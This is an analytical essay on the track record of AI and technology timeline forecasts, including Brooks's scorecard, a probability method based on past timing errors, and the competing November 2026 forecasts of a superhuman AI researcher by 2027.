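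In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was roughly true of many teams at Anthropic, but not of the software industry. Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI", better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. Its author thought it unlikely to come true and wished it were more precise, with intermediate steps to check.

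The State of AI Report, a yearly review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded 69 of its own 12-month forecasts. It counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so about half did not come fully true even though they looked only a year ahead. The forecasts are meant to be bold, so this hit rate can't be compared directly with others.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well" but that he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

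Brooks settled seven more predictions, some of them early, in another update in mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had said that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he saw no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. He had also said no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He has yet to see a robot do even one of these tasks reliably.

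Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event comes in 2029, in 2090 or never, so it can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. His record is good evidence that robots and cars arrive later than their makers promise, but weak evidence of when they will arrive.

Some of Brooks's grades are also debatable. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success. But language models are deep learning, even by his own explanation of how they work. He also predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo has offered this for years, but Brooks objects that remote staff sometimes step in to help its cars. He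 labels achievements "hemming and hawing" when they look like what he said would take longer but differ from what their makers promised. A stricter grader would mark the taxi prediction wrong by several years.

### Too slow and too fast

It would be neat if forecasters had been too slow about what AI can do and too fast about how much people would use it. The record is messier:

| Kind of forecast | Example | Direction of the error |
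|---|---|---|
| Checkable skills, several years ahead | Experts' median for an Olympiad gold was 2030, and superforecasters' was 2035; it came in 2025 | Too slow |
| Checkable skills, months ahead | Forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025; the best score was 81% | Too fast |
| Spending on AI software | The same forecasters expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025 | Too slow |
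| Physical skills | AI researchers expected laundry-folding robots by 2022 | Too fast |
| Physical products in wide use | Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Too fast |

The second and third rows come from a survey of forecasters in 2025, which the AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI analysed together. People and companies paid for AI sooner than the forecasters expected, so in that sense at least, adoption was faster than expected. But revenue measures only what companies buy, and they can take years to reorganise their work around it.

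### From a track record to a probability

A record of timing errors can be turned into probabilities. As an illustration, suppose someone claims at the end of 2026 that a certain AI system will exist by the end of 2029. Ten older forecasts that eventually came true had these timing errors, in years:

- −11 (the $1,000 genome), −5 (a billion-transistor chip) and −1 (chess)
- +1 (videophones), +3 (a 20-petaflop supercomputer) and +3 (computer art)
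- +7 (gene therapy), +9 (virtual-reality headsets), +15 (translating telephones) and +16 (drones in war)

The list leaves out events that never happened, so the calculation also needs a probability $q$ that the system won't arrive by the cutoff date, here 2045. In Mullins's collection, 43% of events had not happened when her team checked, but some still will, so this example sets $q$ at 30%.

If each of the $n = 10$ errors is equally likely to recur, each has a probability of $0.7/10$, or 7%. Two of them would have put the arrival in 2018 and 2024. The system did not arrive then, so we drop those $d = 2$ cases and rescale the rest. A period that contains $k$ of the remaining errors has the probability

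$$P = \frac{(1-q)\,k/n}{1-(1-q)\,d/n}.$$

The arrival falls between now and the end of 2029 only if the error is −1, so the claim has a probability of $0.07/0.86$, or about 8%.

This method assumes that a three-year forecast can miss by as many years as a thirty-year one. Another method assumes that errors are proportional to the length of the forecast. Collins predicted the $1,000 genome 29 years ahead, and it took 18 years, or 62% of the expected wait. For a three-year claim, the same proportion gives 1.9 years. With the second method, we can keep every case, because every proportion gives a date in the future.

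The last column of the table applies this second method to five recent AI forecasts. AI managed simple programming in 63% of the expected time, the school essay in 70%, the Putnam in 26% and the Olympiad gold in 38% (by the experts' median). At 75% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, its scenario would take 133% of the expected time.

| Arrival | Older errors, in years | Older errors, as a share of the horizon | Recent AI errors, as a share of the horizon |
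|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 8% | 21% | 56% |
| 2030–2034 | 24% | 49% | 14% |
| 2035–2045 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Not by 2045 | 35% | 30% | 30% |

The probability that the claim comes true on time rises sevenfold from the first column to the last. The exact figures are unreliable because the lists are short and hand-picked, and the zeros mean only that no case fell in that period. The recent list also consists mostly of skills that a test can check. Adding the late laundry robots as a sixth case lowers the 56% figure to 47%.

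The choice of $q$ matters too. If the chance of no arrival by 2045 is 10%, the first and last columns give 11% and 72% for 2029. If it is 50%, they give 6% and 40%.

Whether predictions of nearer dates have smaller errors depends on what causes the errors. A project that needs only known engineering and runs 50% late will finish a three-year plan a year and a half late. But a date that depends on an idea nobody has had yet can be 15 years off however near it is, like the Japanese panels' date for stopping the spread of cancer.

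A reader who can't decide between the first and last columns could average them and start from 32%. New direct evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong would raise that to about 59%. The starting point matters less as the direct evidence gets stronger.

### Which past cases are relevant?

Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is about which stage of a technology's progress to measure. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it considers "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread,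 and that reshaping the economy takes over 50. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the "this time is different" mistake in all his earlier examples.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace current debates to Vinge's essays and novels of the 1990s and call it a scandal that his dream still shapes those debates. The link is real, but we can't judge whether an idea is true by where it came from.

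The best argument against applying this record to AI is that AI might do AI research, whereas electricity could not invent better generators. If AI can do this, progress could speed up in a way that no earlier technology allowed, and forecasts based on earlier technologies would be too slow. Past forecasters made similar arguments, though. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and Kurzweil expected accelerating progress partly for that reason, but clock speeds still stalled. Supporters of short timelines can answer that people still did most of the thinking in those decades, so the speed of human work limited progress.

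The most relevant past cases depend on the claim. The recent record of AI tests is the closest match for a claim that AI will pass some difficult test, and it supports earlier dates for forecasts several years ahead. Claims about robots, or about companies reorganising their work, are much more like the older cases in which adoption came later than predicted. A claim that AI will take over AI research has no close precedent in either group, so assessing it depends mostly on direct evidence of how much of that research AI already does.

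### Two forecasts from November 10, 2026

The two camps published new statements on the same day. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

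Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so Lifland's team estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. In August, even under their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of AI contributing that much by November below 4%.

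If one model gave a 4% probability to what then happened and a rival gave it 20%, the odds should shift by a factor of five in the rival's favour. But the observation is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would raise the pace to between 1.08 and 2.5 times the old one. The 80% is a guess, and the public version of the report omits some of the most important evidence.

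Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on the same recent acceleration or on Anthropic's own account of its work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

The group's past revisions are a partial check on its honesty. Its dates moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's dates have moved earlier again since then. A good forecaster should revise in both directions, because anyone who can predict the next revision should already have made it. But Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in three months, so the latest one needs a wide margin of error.

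Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of that change. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to speed them up. Their argument fits the record of genomics very well, but they give no dates, so nobody can calculate a timing error if they are wrong.

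In principle both forecasts could come true, since a company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts changed slowly. The disagreement is about research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote for them.

METR's newest results give both sides some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. If models start to do well at such work,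 one of the strongest objections to the 2027 forecast will no longer hold.

The 2027 forecast may also become impossible to grade, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then called for a slower pace, without giving details. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, graders will have to decide whether such steps amounted to a substantial slowdown, which would excuse the miss.
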